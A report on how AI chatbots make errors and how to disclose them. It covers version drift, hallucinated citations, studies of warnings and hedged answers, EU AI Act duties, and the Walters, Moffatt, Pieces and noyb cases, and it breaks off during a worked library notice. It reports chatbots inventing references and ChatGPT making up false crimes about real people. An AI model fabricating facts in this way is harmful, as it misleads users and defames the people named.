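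More than half of the references from Elicit and SciSpace were also off topic. The strict test required the prompt's keywords to appear in a paper's title, abstract or keyword list. But the result fits the legal findings: retrieval can nearly eliminate invented sources and still supply ones that do not help the user.

### Why a published error rate may not apply

The model behind a tool can change without notice if the developer uses an alias such as "gpt-3.5-turbo". Chen and colleagues compared GPT-3.5's March and June 2023 versions:

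| Task | March | June |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether a number is prime | 49.6% | 76.2% |
| Writing code that runs exactly as delivered | 22.0% | 2.0% |
| Writing code that runs once software removes the text around it | 46.0% | 48.0% |

An update can improve a model and still break a tool that uses it. In March, the model tended to answer "No" to the prime number questions before working them out, even when the working that followed reached the right answer. The June version usually did the working first. Its code was about as good as before, but it added formatting marks that stopped the code from running.

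GPT-3.5 also became worse at answering questions through the program that searches Wikipedia, and its share of exactly correct answers fell by almost nine percentage points. *ChatLog* (2023) found a similar drop in ChatGPT's reading comprehension score on supplied Wikipedia passages, from 58 to 48 per cent between March and April 2023.

A model's average accuracy can stay stable while many of its answers change. On a US medical licensing exam, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell by only 0.8 percentage points between March and June, but 27.9 per cent of its answers changed. Some answers would have changed even without an update. To estimate how many, Chen and colleagues ran each version twice on an opinion survey. Answers differed between the two runs on 2.8 per cent of questions for the March version and 7.0 per cent for the June version, while answers differed between the two versions on 27 per cent.

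Models released after GPT-3.5 have also changed without notice. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites researchers who tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same name, two months apart, and found that the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. Updates do not always reduce errors. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) reports that rates of hallucinated citations did not consistently fall across eight generations of ChatGPT models, and that GPT-5.1 did worse than the best GPT-4o release from mid-2024.

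A downloaded copy of Llama isn't silently updated, but its operator may have compressed or fine-tuned it. Developers often round a model's weights to save memory, which shrinks a 70-billion-parameter model from about 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight to about 35 at 4 bits. Rounding slightly changes the scores of possible tokens, which can change an answer when two tokens have similar scores. Fine-tuning can have a larger effect. For example, DeepSeek's distilled version of Llama 3.1 8B is less accurate than the original. The operator therefore needs to measure the error rate of the modified copy.

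Results can also vary between runs of the same tool. *Beyond accuracy* (Zhang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models, none of them Llama, on the same task three times through their public websites. Each model had to extract eight details about each of 60 exam questions from an uploaded document. Gemini 3.5 Flash got everything right in one run and refused the task in the other two. GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2.6 were perfect in two runs and failed completely in the third. With only one run, any of these three models could have ranked among the best or the worst.

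Most of those failures were obvious, because the user received no table or only part of one. Others were easy to miss. The exam's author had marked one introductory question as needing only basic awareness, but four models changed the label to "mastery". Three runs can show that a tool is unreliable but are too few to estimate how often it fails.

### Meta AI and three other chatbots in March 2026

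De Caro, Della Rocca and colleagues (2026) tested the free web version of Meta AI on 24 and 25 March 2026, along with ChatGPT, Grok and Perplexity, in *Comparative Evaluation of AI Chatbots for Medical Research*. They report that Meta AI was running a Llama 3 series model, though outsiders cannot easily confirm which version a website uses.

The researchers asked each chatbot in Italian for ten articles on each of three subjects: hospital sanitation, vaccination against human papillomavirus, and the toxicity of aflatoxins, which are poisons from mould. They made each request three times in new browser sessions, so each chatbot had to supply 90 references. Checkers who did not know which chatbot had supplied a reference compared its details with scientific databases.

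| Chatbot | Every detail correct | At least one error | Of these, no such article exists | No article supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok | 71 | 11 | 0 | 8 |
| ChatGPT | 46 | 25 | 10 | 19 |
| Perplexity | 11 | 16 | 8 | 63 |
| Meta AI | 0 | 10 | 4 | 80 |

The last column includes error messages and sources that were not articles, such as websites and guidelines. Meta AI listed articles in response to only one of nine requests. All ten references it listed contained errors, and four described articles that do not exist. The six real articles had a median of 1,068 citations, which fits the earlier evidence that models recall famous papers best.

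ChatGPT's results varied sharply between runs. On vaccination, it gave 12 fully correct references across the first two runs but only one in the third, so a user who had checked the first list would have had little warning about the third.

By the time De Caro and colleagues published their results in November, Meta had moved Meta AI from Llama to Muse Spark. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) notes the same problem in law, where tools change faster than researchers evaluate them.

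Newer chatbots still make factual errors. In August 2026 the British fact-checking charity Full Fact reported that several models had given it misinformation about fake content and false claims circulating online. Some of the errors came after Full Fact had published articles on those claims, so publishing a correction did not ensure that a chatbot would find and use it.

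## Whether warnings change what readers believe

Many chatbots display a line near the text box telling users that answers may contain mistakes. A warning like this prevents an error from doing harm only if it passes four steps:

1. The reader sees the warning.
2. The reader understands that the answer on the screen could be wrong.
3. The reader trusts wrong answers less, while losing little or no trust in correct ones.
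4. The reader checks the doubtful answers and finds the errors.

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews research on these questions, focusing mainly on chatbots that people take to speak for an organisation, such as a company's customer service assistant. The review was published in *Current Opinion in Psychology* and co-written by a staff member of the consulting firm Analysis Group (Analysis Group, 2026). It distinguishes scepticism (recognising that an answer may need checking), verification (checking it) and reliance (letting it affect a decision). All 18 studies in its table examine reliance, but only six examine verification and two examine scepticism. So when a warning doesn't change people's decisions, most of these studies can't show at which step it failed.

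General warnings are among the easiest measures for an organisation to adopt, but according to the review, they have the weakest and most mixed effects. Few studies have observed customers using a real organisation's chatbot, so most of the evidence comes from related tasks such as quizzes and simulated searches.

### How often chatbots include a warning

OpenAI has changed the wording of its on-screen warning. *The ethics of using artificial intelligence in scientific research* quotes an early version, "ChatGPT may produce inaccurate information about people, places, or facts", and a later one that warns that ChatGPT can make mistakes and suggests checking important information. The later version no longer names any kind of error. When a user copies an answer into an email, neither on-screen warning goes with it, but a warning inside the answer can.

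In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) asked each model 500 medical questions three times and counted warnings in the answers that the model was not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice.

| Release year given in the study | Models | Answers with a disclaimer |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 26.3% |
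| 2023 | GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, Grok Beta | 12.4% |
| 2024 | Nine models, including GPT-4o | 7.5% |
| 2025 | GPT-4.5, Grok 3, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.97% |

The researchers collected all the answers between February and April 2025, so the table compares models by release date and does not track what users saw in each year. The first row covers only GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the researchers probably tested its January 2024 snapshot, not a version from 2022. The model included a disclaimer in 80.7 per cent of answers about mental health but only 0.3 per cent of answers about drug safety and interactions.

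Sharma and colleagues report a similar fall in disclaimers for questions about medical images, from 19.6 per cent in 2023 to 1.05 per cent in 2025. The 2025 figure doesn't match their results for individual models. Gemini 2.0 Flash included a disclaimer for 26 to 69 per cent of images, depending on the type of image, and a simple average of the four 2025 models would be about 10 per cent.

The count excludes advice to see a doctor, which is much more common. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026) examined 35,055 responses to questions about mental-health treatment. Only 11.2 per cent contained a statement that the model was not a doctor or not qualified, but 85.4 per cent advised consulting a professional. Both figures were lower when the person asking was a clinician (5.5 and 65.9 per cent) than when the question was about the person's own care (13.8 and 95.1 per cent). The two studies used different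 questions and models, so they don't show whether disclaimers became more common after 2025. Advice to see a doctor is also not a warning that the answer may be false, and a reader can accept the advice without doubting the answer.

### General warnings

Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, ran a randomised trial in which medical students used ChatGPT to help with diagnoses, some with the standard warning and others without it. According to Blanchard and colleagues, the warning did not change how the students responded to ChatGPT's advice.

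Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025), in *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, tested a warning on the general public. They used ChatGPT 3.5 to write a one-sided article supporting trickle-down economics, the theory that tax cuts for the rich benefit everyone. In the first experiment, 603 Americans read either this article or an unrelated one about a radio host, then rated their agreement with statements about economics. One group saw ChatGPT's own disclaimer after the misleading article: "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info."

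The article shifted readers' opinions, and the disclaimer made no detectable difference. The data were almost six times as likely if the disclaimer had no effect on agreement as if it had one. Each page stayed on the screen for a minimum time, so most participants probably saw the disclaimer, and it failed at some point after they saw it.

Another group first read a 174-word passage explaining that AI systems can repeat human biases and produce false claims. The passage lowered their trust in AI-generated information, but the article influenced them just as much. Spearing and colleagues suggest that these readers were more sceptical but did not know enough economics to see what was wrong with the arguments.

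The second experiment, with 620 new participants, supports that explanation. The article now contained invented experts and statistics, and some readers afterwards saw a 77-word correction with criticisms of the theory and a statement that fact-checkers had found the article misleading. The correction reduced the article's influence. When readers also received a longer version of the lesson beforehand, the researchers detected no influence. But the correction did not do significantly better than the lesson alone, and a tool can add a correction only to an answer already identified as wrong. The article was also a deliberately persuasive essay, so readers might respond differently to an accidental error in a short factual answer.

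Blanchard and colleagues point out that the organisation that posts a warning often advertises the same tool as reliable, which may cancel the warning's effect. In a similar test by Spearing and colleagues, a 169-word passage praising AI systems did not raise readers' trust, though an advertisement for a particular product could work differently.

A general warning had some effect in one experiment. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, asked 400 people to answer two difficult questions from the American law school admission test and to estimate the number of beans in two photographs of jars. Participants answered, saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. The researchers arranged for about half of the law-test advice to be wrong. One group saw a sentence at the end of the advice reminding them to verify it. A second group saw uncertain words highlighted, and a third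 saw an argument that implied the answer without stating it. The table covers the law-test cases in which a participant's first answer differed from the advice.

| Form of the advice | Followed it when it was right | Followed it when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No warning | 66% | 56% |
| Reminder to verify | 71% | 44% |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% |
| Answer implied | 58% | 37% |

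The reminder was the only measure that significantly improved the ratio between the two columns. The other two made people less willing to follow either correct or incorrect advice, though the drop for correct advice could be due to chance. On the jars, no measure improved the ratio. The researchers made 36 comparisons like these, so one or two would look significant by chance, and the evidence for the reminder comes from two law-test questions. Participants had also given their own answer before seeing the advice, which may have made them more critical than someone who just asks a chatbot.

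People's own reports add little evidence on whether warnings change what they believe. In *The Transparency Trap* (2026), participants rated paragraphs of advice with disclaimers. Their trust averaged 3.94 out of 5 over 378 responses, and they rated the disclaimers' influence on them at 3.25 out of 5. These averages can't show whether a disclaimer raised or lowered anyone's trust, although the paper's subtitle says that disclaimers create overconfidence.

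### Uncertainty stated inside the answer

A hedge such as "I'm not sure, but" applies to one answer, so the reader doesn't have to work out whether it is relevant. *I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested hedges with 404 people, who each answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could use any source they liked. Three of the four groups also saw a fictional search engine's answers, which the researchers had adapted from Microsoft's Copilot. Half of these answers were wrong. In two of these groups, half began with a hedge, either in the first person or in an impersonal form such as "It's not clear, but". The table shows the estimated percentage of questions that participants answered correctly.

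| Group | When the tool was right | When the tool was wrong | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers without hedges | 88.5 | 33.0 | 63.9 |
| First-person hedges | 90.2 | 47.8 | 72.8 |
| Impersonal hedges | 88.7 | 40.1 | 67.9 |
| No AI answers | 77.9 | 64.7 | 74.2 |

First-person hedges raised people's overall accuracy by about nine points. The smaller gain from impersonal hedges could be due to chance. On questions the tool got wrong, people who saw first-person hedges still did much worse than people who had no tool.

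If a tool hedges only some answers, readers may treat the rest as certain. One participant wrote that when the AI seemed confident, "I assumed he was correct most of the time". But there was no sign that participants became more credulous overall. When the tool gave a wrong answer without a hedge, participants in the impersonal group were right 32.8 per cent of the time, almost the same as the group that never saw hedges. The first-person group was right 43.6 per cent of the time, so the hedges may have made people more careful about other answers too.

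The researchers placed the hedges at random, so the experiment measured how people react to hedges, not whether a model can put them in the right places. The open-weight models that Sadi and colleagues tested left most of their wrong answers unhedged. Microsoft includes first-person hedges as an example in its design guidance, but it warns that measures against over-reliance can backfire and tells designers to test them with a tool's actual users.

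Small changes in wording can greatly affect how much readers rely on an answer. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) examined how often people would use a model's answer to a trivia question instead of looking it up. They relied on the answer 4 per cent of the time when it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52 per cent when it began "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96 per cent when it began "I am certain it's". The published rates are all multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 responses for each phrase. The broad pattern still clearly shows that readers understand hedges, so a hedge is much less likely than a general notice to fail at the second step.

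### What GPT-3.5's readers thought it knew

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, compared a model's confidence in its answers with readers' confidence in them. They measured GPT-3.5's confidence by the probabilities it assigned to the options in multiple-choice questions. They showed 41 people the model's answers with its usual explanations and asked them how likely each answer was to be correct.

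GPT-3.5 assigned a higher probability to a right answer than to a wrong one about 75 per cent of the time. The readers' estimates ranked the right answer higher only 59 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent expected from guessing. The model's probabilities therefore contained useful information about its errors that readers did not get from its explanations. Results for Google's PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o were similar.

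Another 179 people saw explanations of different lengths, worded to express low, medium or high confidence. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. The shortest version gave only the answer and a confidence level. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers but no better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. A tool that lengthens its explanations to win users' trust can therefore make its errors more convincing.

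The researchers also estimated what would happen if the wording matched the model's internal confidence. They reused the responses they had already collected, keeping only those where the two matched, such as a cautious explanation paired with a low probability. For these responses, readers' confidence was closer to the model's accuracy, and readers were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The researchers did not test a tool that chose its wording this way. The method also depends on how well the model's probabilities match its accuracy, and Llama 2's matched poorly on legal questions.

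### From doubt to a successful check

In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, seeing an AI answer made people much less likely to search the internet. About 93 per cent of people without AI answers reported searching, compared with 19 per cent of those who saw answers without hedges. A first-person hedge raised the share who searched from 23 to 34 per cent for the hedged answer.

Self-reports can also exaggerate how much people check. Participants said they based 64 to 72 per cent of their responses to the tool's answers on reading the linked sources, but they had clicked a link in only 31 to 35 per cent of cases. One participant said that an answer must be right if a link's title matched it.

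Readers who doubt an answer still need a way to find the right one. In the multiple-choice experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, people could use only their own knowledge and the model's explanation, and they chose the model's answer 82 per cent of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33 per cent of the time, while the model was right on 39 per cent of those questions. Similarly, most of the people who checked answers for Zhou and colleagues were not experts, and they often accepted wrong answers.

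Sources make checking easier. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), sources reduced people's reliance on wrong answers and increased it on right ones. Explanations on their own increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, according to Blanchard and colleagues. Their review also cites an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues in which descriptions of where an AI system tends to fail helped people find its errors in three fields. These results favour telling readers where errors are likely or giving them sources to check, but the sources have to be relevant and the links have to work.

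### Warning fatigue

Bo and colleagues suggest that people may learn to ignore a message that appears with every answer, and that a fixed disclaimer may work best for new or occasional users. Their participants saw the disclaimer only four times, in a session that usually lasted less than 10 minutes. The experiments by Spearing and colleagues and by Kim and colleagues took about 10 and 20 minutes respectively. None of the three studies followed people long enough to show whether a warning loses its effect, so their results may overstate how well a warning works on someone who sees it every day.

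Tools could show a warning only when an error is more likely, or vary the warning's wording. Bo and colleagues propose both ideas but did not test them. The first would also require a reliable signal of when to warn, such as disagreement between repeated answers.

### Lower trust in correct answers

A warning that makes people doubt everything can do more harm than good if the tool is usually right, and some evidence suggests this happens. Kim and colleagues compared individual answers within the group that saw impersonal hedges. A hedge raised participants' accuracy from 32.8 to 48.0 per cent when the tool was wrong, but lowered it from 94.8 to 83.1 per cent when the tool was right.

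If those effects held for every tool, hedging every answer from a tool that is right half the time would raise users' accuracy by about 15 points on the questions it gets wrong and lower it by about 12 on those it gets right, a small net gain. For a tool that is right 90 per cent of the time, the same hedges would lower users' accuracy by about 9 points overall. The gains and losses would balance for a tool that is right about 57 per cent of the time. First-person hedges lower accuracy by only three or four points on correct answers, so their break-even point is higher, at roughly 70 to 74 per cent.

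These estimates are rough because they come from an exploratory analysis of eight questions. The comparison between whole groups is more encouraging. When the tool was right, neither group that saw hedges did worse than the group that saw none. However, first-person hedges reduced people's willingness to use the system again from 3.25 to 2.91 out of 5.

The best approach is to hedge only the answers that are likely to be wrong. Steyvers and colleagues' analysis supports this, but a trial in a live tool would be a stronger test.

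### Over-reliance on accurate tools

Better tools may make users less careful. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), people who trusted a chatbot more did better when it was right and worse when it was wrong. The study measured people's trust but did not manipulate it, so other differences between them could explain the result.

Readers can check less and still accept fewer errors if the tool is more accurate. If a tool is wrong 40 times in 100 and readers catch half of the errors, they accept 20. If a better tool is wrong 5 times in 100 and readers catch only one error, they accept 4. Missed errors are most dangerous where a single one can do serious harm, as in medicine, and expertise does not remove the danger. NEJM Clinician describes a trial in which 44 physicians with 20 hours of AI training could consult GPT-4o about six fictitious patients. Those who received advice with deliberate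 errors had significantly lower diagnostic scores than those who received correct advice. The trial had no untrained group, so it could not measure how much the training helped.

People might instead learn from experience how far to trust a tool. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this by having people discuss five reasoning questions with an AI assistant that was always right, always wrong or right half the time. Some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation. With this feedback, the reliable assistant persuaded people 67 per cent of the time and the unreliable one 21 per cent. Without it, the unreliable assistant persuaded people 48 per cent of the time, compared with 38 per cent for the reliable one.

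Trust began high and fell only when people saw evidence of mistakes, so an accurate record mostly preserved over-reliance that already existed. None of the participants saw a warning, so the experiment doesn't show whether one would have helped. Feedback worked better than any general warning described here, but it is hard to provide outside a laboratory because someone who asks a chatbot about a drug interaction or a local law may never learn that the answer was wrong.

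## What a disclosure of possible errors should contain

Readers can learn from a label such as "AI-generated" where a text came from, but not how often such texts are wrong, what kinds of mistake to expect or how to find them. European law now requires many tools to carry a label, but very few have to describe their errors. Judges and regulators have so far given very different weight to warnings.

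### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act distinguishes *providers*, which develop an AI system or put it on the market, from *deployers*, which use one in their work. A library that builds its own tool on a Llama model may be both. Articles 13 and 50 of the Act contain the main duties to disclose:

| What the organisation must disclose | Who informs whom | Start date |
|---|---|---|
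| People are dealing with an AI system (Article 50) | Provider informs users | 2 August 2026 |
| A text on a matter of public interest is AI-generated (Article 50) | Deployer informs readers | 2 August 2026 |
| The accuracy and limits of a high-risk system (Article 13) | Provider informs deployer | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |

The duty to identify a chatbot as AI applies whatever its level of risk, unless the context makes this obvious, according to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026). The Digital Omnibus, a law amending the AI Act that took effect on 27 July 2026, gave organisations more time to meet the rules for high-risk systems, but The DPO Centre's *EU AI Act updates* notes that it did not delay the main duties in Article 50. Content-generating systems already on the market had an extra four months, until 2 December 2026, to meet the core requirement on marking their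 content, as Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* explains.

A tool can comply with those duties by displaying a label that gives no information about its accuracy. But Article 13 requires the provider's instructions to state "the level of accuracy, including its metrics" found in testing, and any known circumstances that could change that level (European Commission's *Article 13*). The instructions must also cover foreseeable risks, human oversight, maintenance and, where applicable, how to interpret the output. A recital, which is explanatory and not binding, adds that deployers should be able to understand a system's "strengths and limitations" (Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 72*).

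But Article 13 applies only to high-risk systems. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 13*, the 2027 date is for a list of sensitive uses, such as recruitment, and the 2028 date is for regulated products, such as medical devices. Most summarising tools and writing aids probably fall outside both groups. Even for a high-risk system, the article requires the information to go to the hospital or employer using the system, not to the patient or job applicant.

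Readers gain little from contract terms. According to a complaint by the Austrian privacy organisation noyb (2025), OpenAI's terms in March 2025 warned that output "may not always be accurate" and might misrepresent real people, places or facts. Developers who build tools on OpenAI's models accept such terms, but people who use those tools may never see them. Meta also sets licence conditions for using and distributing Llama models, so an operator needs to check the licence and use policy for the version it runs.

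### Walters v. OpenAI and the weight of a warning

In 2023 the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit by the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. ChatGPT accurately summarised parts of the complaint that he pasted in. He then gave it a link to the complaint. ChatGPT replied that it could not open the link, but after repeated attempts it produced a summary saying that the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzling from the group. The lawsuit actually concerned the conduct of Washington state's attorney general. Riehl established within about 90 minutes that the accusation was false, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025).

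Walters sued for defamation. On 19 May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI on three independent grounds:

- A reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have taken the output as fact.
- Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault.
- Walters admitted that the output had done him no damage.

Warnings helped OpenAI on the first two grounds. Some were general, such as the one in the terms of use. Others were specific to Riehl's request, where ChatGPT had replied that it couldn't read the document and that the lawsuit was more recent than its knowledge cutoff. Riehl also had the complaint in front of him and knew from experience that ChatGPT made things up. The ruling therefore leaves open how much protection a general warning alone would give a company.

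In deciding whether OpenAI was at fault, the judge relied on an expert's unchallenged testimony that the company led the industry in reducing errors. Eric Goldman notes in his blog post *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* that a company as large as OpenAI in effect sets the industry standard, which could put smaller companies at a disadvantage. A small firm that copies OpenAI's warning may therefore not get the same protection.

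The ruling's reasoning may also become harder to apply over time. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, argues that as people come to trust AI more, courts will find it harder to assume that users don't take its output as fact. Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era*, a 2026 law firm memorandum, describes two pending cases that could test this. In one, the solar company Wolf River Electric alleges that Google's AI-generated search summary falsely said that Minnesota's attorney general had sued the company, and that customers then cancelled contracts. In the other, the activist Robby Starbuck alleges that Google's chatbots invented criminal accusations against him. Google argues, among other things, that its tools warned users about possible inaccuracies. Readers in these cases may not have been able to check the claims as Riehl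 could.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada and the operator's responsibility

A Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for a wrong answer from its website's chatbot. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot about reduced bereavement fares. It replied that customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but the page it linked to ruled out requests after travel. Moffatt paid $1,630.36 for two flights and applied for the reduction, which the airline refused.

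In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot told customers. Civil Resolution Tribunal member Christopher Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline "responsible for all the information on its website". He found that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the chatbot, and that Air Canada had not explained why customers should have to double-check one part of the site against another. He awarded $650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

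The decision comes from a small-claims tribunal, so it carries limited weight elsewhere. Air Canada gave no information about how the chatbot worked, and the conversation took place 19 days before ChatGPT opened to the public, so the software may not have been a language model. The tribunal mentioned no warning beside the chatbot. Air Canada cited its contract terms but never produced them, so the tribunal did not decide whether suitable terms would have protected the airline.

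A link to the correct information did not protect Air Canada from liability, because nothing in the answer gave Moffatt a reason to trust the linked page over the answer. A notice that relies on a link should therefore give users that reason. Operators can also check their own rules and prices more easily than most facts before a tool displays them.

### Pieces Technologies and an advertised error rate

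Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sold hospitals a generative AI tool that summarised patients' conditions and treatment. At least four major Texas hospitals were giving it patient data in real time. The company advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000, according to the Texas Attorney General's *Attorney General Ken Paxton Reaches Settlement* (2024). Paxton's investigation found that the company's accuracy figures were probably wrong and may have deceived hospitals.

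The September 2024 settlement imposed no fine. It requires Pieces either to explain what each advertised metric means or to have an independent auditor substantiate it, according to Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*. The explanation must include how the metric is calculated, and Pieces must give customers documentation of the product's known limits and of misuses that make errors more likely, according to The HIPAA Journal's *Texas Attorney General Resolves Investigation of GenAI Healthcare Technology Firm*. The agreement lasts five years, though the attorney general can end it after one year if Pieces asks.

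Pieces denied wrongdoing and stood by its figure. It told The HIPAA Journal that the dispute concerned hallucination rates within a system that classifies errors by severity, and that the industry has no common system for this. If that is right, it is even more important to explain how errors are classified, because a hospital can't interpret a rate of "severe" errors without knowing who decides what is severe.

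A disclosure should also state the unit of its error rate. If a summary contains 20 statements, one severe error per 100,000 statements means about one in every 5,000 summaries, 20 times the rate a reader might assume if they thought the figure was per summary. A rate this low is also hard to establish. A company would need to check about 300,000 outputs and find no severe errors to be 95 per cent confident that the true rate was below 1 in 100,000.

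### The noyb complaints and the accuracy of personal data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and to take every reasonable step to erase or correct inaccurate data. noyb has filed two complaints alleging that ChatGPT breaks this rule.

The 2024 complaint concerned a public figure whose birthday ChatGPT repeatedly got wrong. OpenAI replied that it could not correct the date. According to noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can't correct it* (2024), it could block information on certain prompts, but that would have filtered out everything about him. The 2025 complaint concerned Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian who had never been accused of a crime. When he asked ChatGPT about himself, it said he had murdered two of his sons and tried to kill the third. The false story included his real home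 town and the correct number of sons.

Lawyers at noyb argue in *AI hallucinations* (2025) that telling users to check important information cannot replace the legal duty to be accurate. OpenAI told Euronews (2025) that the complaint concerned an older version of ChatGPT and that web search had since improved its accuracy. noyb agrees that ChatGPT stopped repeating the false story about Arve Hjalmar Holmen once it could search the web, but argues that the false data may remain in the model. Reporters at The Decoder could not reproduce the output (*ChatGPT's bizarre child murder claims about Arve Hjalmar Holmen*), and without the full chat history they could not rule out that earlier prompts had influenced it.

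European data protection authorities have taken a position close to noyb's. In May 2024, their joint task force on ChatGPT gave the preliminary view that OpenAI's transparency measures helped to prevent misinterpretation but were "not sufficient to comply with the data accuracy principle", as quoted in Silicon Republic's *ChatGPT still not meeting EU data accuracy standards, says EDPB* (2024). Ireland's regulator took over both complaints, and noyb's logs still listed the 2024 case (*C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*) as pending in late 2025 and the Holmen complaint as pending in early 2026.

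Regulators have few precedents to follow. Italy's data protection authority fined OpenAI €15 million in 2024 for other breaches, but a Rome court annulled the fine in March 2026. By then, no other European authority had issued a final decision about ChatGPT's launch period, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026).

The Georgia court considered whether a reader would believe a false statement, and a warning can affect that. But the GDPR requires statements about people to be accurate, and a warning doesn't correct a false one. An operator whose tool writes about identifiable people therefore needs a way to correct or block errors, whatever its notice contains.

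### What to include

A useful disclosure has eight parts in addition to the AI label. The table gives the basis for each. "Required" means a law or settlement imposes the part on at least some tools. "Inferred" means the part follows from the evidence about errors, although no rule or experiment directly supports it.

| Part of the disclosure | Basis |
|---|---|
| Model, version and date | Inferred |
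| Kinds of error, with examples | Officially recommended in high-risk settings; supported by experiment. Separating factual from reasoning errors is inferred |
| Measured error rate, or a statement that none exists | Required for high-risk systems in the EU from December 2027 or August 2028; inferred for other tools |
| Source of the information | Supported by experiment |
| What a person checked | Human oversight measures required for the same high-risk systems; inferred for other tools |
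| What to verify and how | Officially recommended in high-risk settings; weakly supported by experiment |
| Who corrects errors | Correction of personal data required by the GDPR; naming a contact is inferred |
| Placement | Conspicuous disclosure required of Pieces; warnings inside answers supported by experiment |

The official recommendations come from Recital 72 and the Texas attorney general, who wrote that companies selling AI for high-risk settings owe it to the public to be open about "their risks, limitations, and appropriate use".

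A notice that names only "Llama" or "GPT" could refer to any of dozens of models. The operator should give the full name, such as Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the date it installed the model, and any fine-tuning or compression. Answers can change from one version to the next, so the operator should stop citing an error rate when the model changes. An operator that rents a model under an alias should either switch to a fixed snapshot or disclose that the supplier can change the model without notice.

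A disclosure should describe factual and reasoning errors separately, because readers check a fact by looking it up and a conclusion by working it out again. Many readers won't know the word "hallucination", so "wrong facts" and "wrong conclusions from correct facts" are clearer. The best examples are the tool's own mistakes, since in an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues, knowing where a system tends to fail helped people find errors.

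An error rate is meaningful only if the operator also states the task, the number of questions, the denominator, the date and who or what graded the answers. If a second model did the grading, the operator should also report how often its grades matched those of human graders. An operator that hasn't measured anything should say so rather than quote a figure from a public leaderboard, which probably covers a different task.

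An answer may come from a document that the tool fetched or from the model's stored knowledge. Links worked well in experiments, and a link to the relevant passage saves the reader a search. For answers from stored knowledge, the notice should give the model's knowledge cutoff, which was one of the facts that counted against Walters.

"Reviewed by experts" is ambiguous. The experts may have written the instructions, graded a sample of earlier answers, or read the answer now on the screen. The operator should specify which of these happened and, if nobody has read the answer, say so in the notice.

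Advice on checking should tell readers which claims are most likely to be wrong and where to check them. "Check important information" does neither. There is little evidence that simple reminders to verify work, and nobody has shown that more detailed advice works better, but it gives a willing reader somewhere to start.

Operators also need someone to receive complaints and act on them. Air Canada's staff recorded the chatbot's mistake for correction only after Moffatt sent them a screenshot, nearly three months after the conversation. Quinn Emanuel advises AI companies to set up a procedure for complaints about false output, because ignoring complaints may strengthen a later legal claim. Operators can correct a source document, block an answer or stop the tool from answering a type of question, but they usually can't edit an individual fact in the model.

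Pieces must make its disclosures "clear and conspicuous". Rangel (2024) explains in *Novel Settlement Reached in Generative AI Deceptive Trade Practices Healthcare Investigation* that this means they must be easy for an ordinary person to notice and understand. A disclosure on a page of terms fails that standard. The main warning belongs beside or inside the answer, so that it stays with the text when someone copies it. The test results can go on a linked page.

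### A worked notice

In this invented example, a public library runs a question-answering tool on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The tool searches the catalogue and the library's web pages, but it answers questions about local history from the model's stored knowledge. In November 2026 the librarians test it on 400 questions chosen at random from those users asked in October. It answers 300 correctly and 72 wrongly, and declines to answer 28. Of the wrong answers, 50 contain factual errors and 22 contain reasoning errors.

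The tool was wrong on 72 of 400 questions, or 18 per cent. Another random sample would give a slightly different figure, and the usual formula estimates the range:

0.18 ± 1.96 × √(0.18 × 0.82 / 400) = 0.18 ± 0.038.

The library can therefore report that the tool answered 18 per cent of questions wrongly, with a 95 per cent confidence range of about 14 to 22. Without the 28 abstentions, 72 of the tool's 372 answers were wrong, or 19.4 per cent. The range allows only for chance in the selection of questions, not for mistakes by the graders, a change of model or a change in what users ask.

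A weak notice at the bottom of the screen might read:

> This content is AI-generated and may contain mistakes. Please check important information.

A better one would appear directly under each answer:

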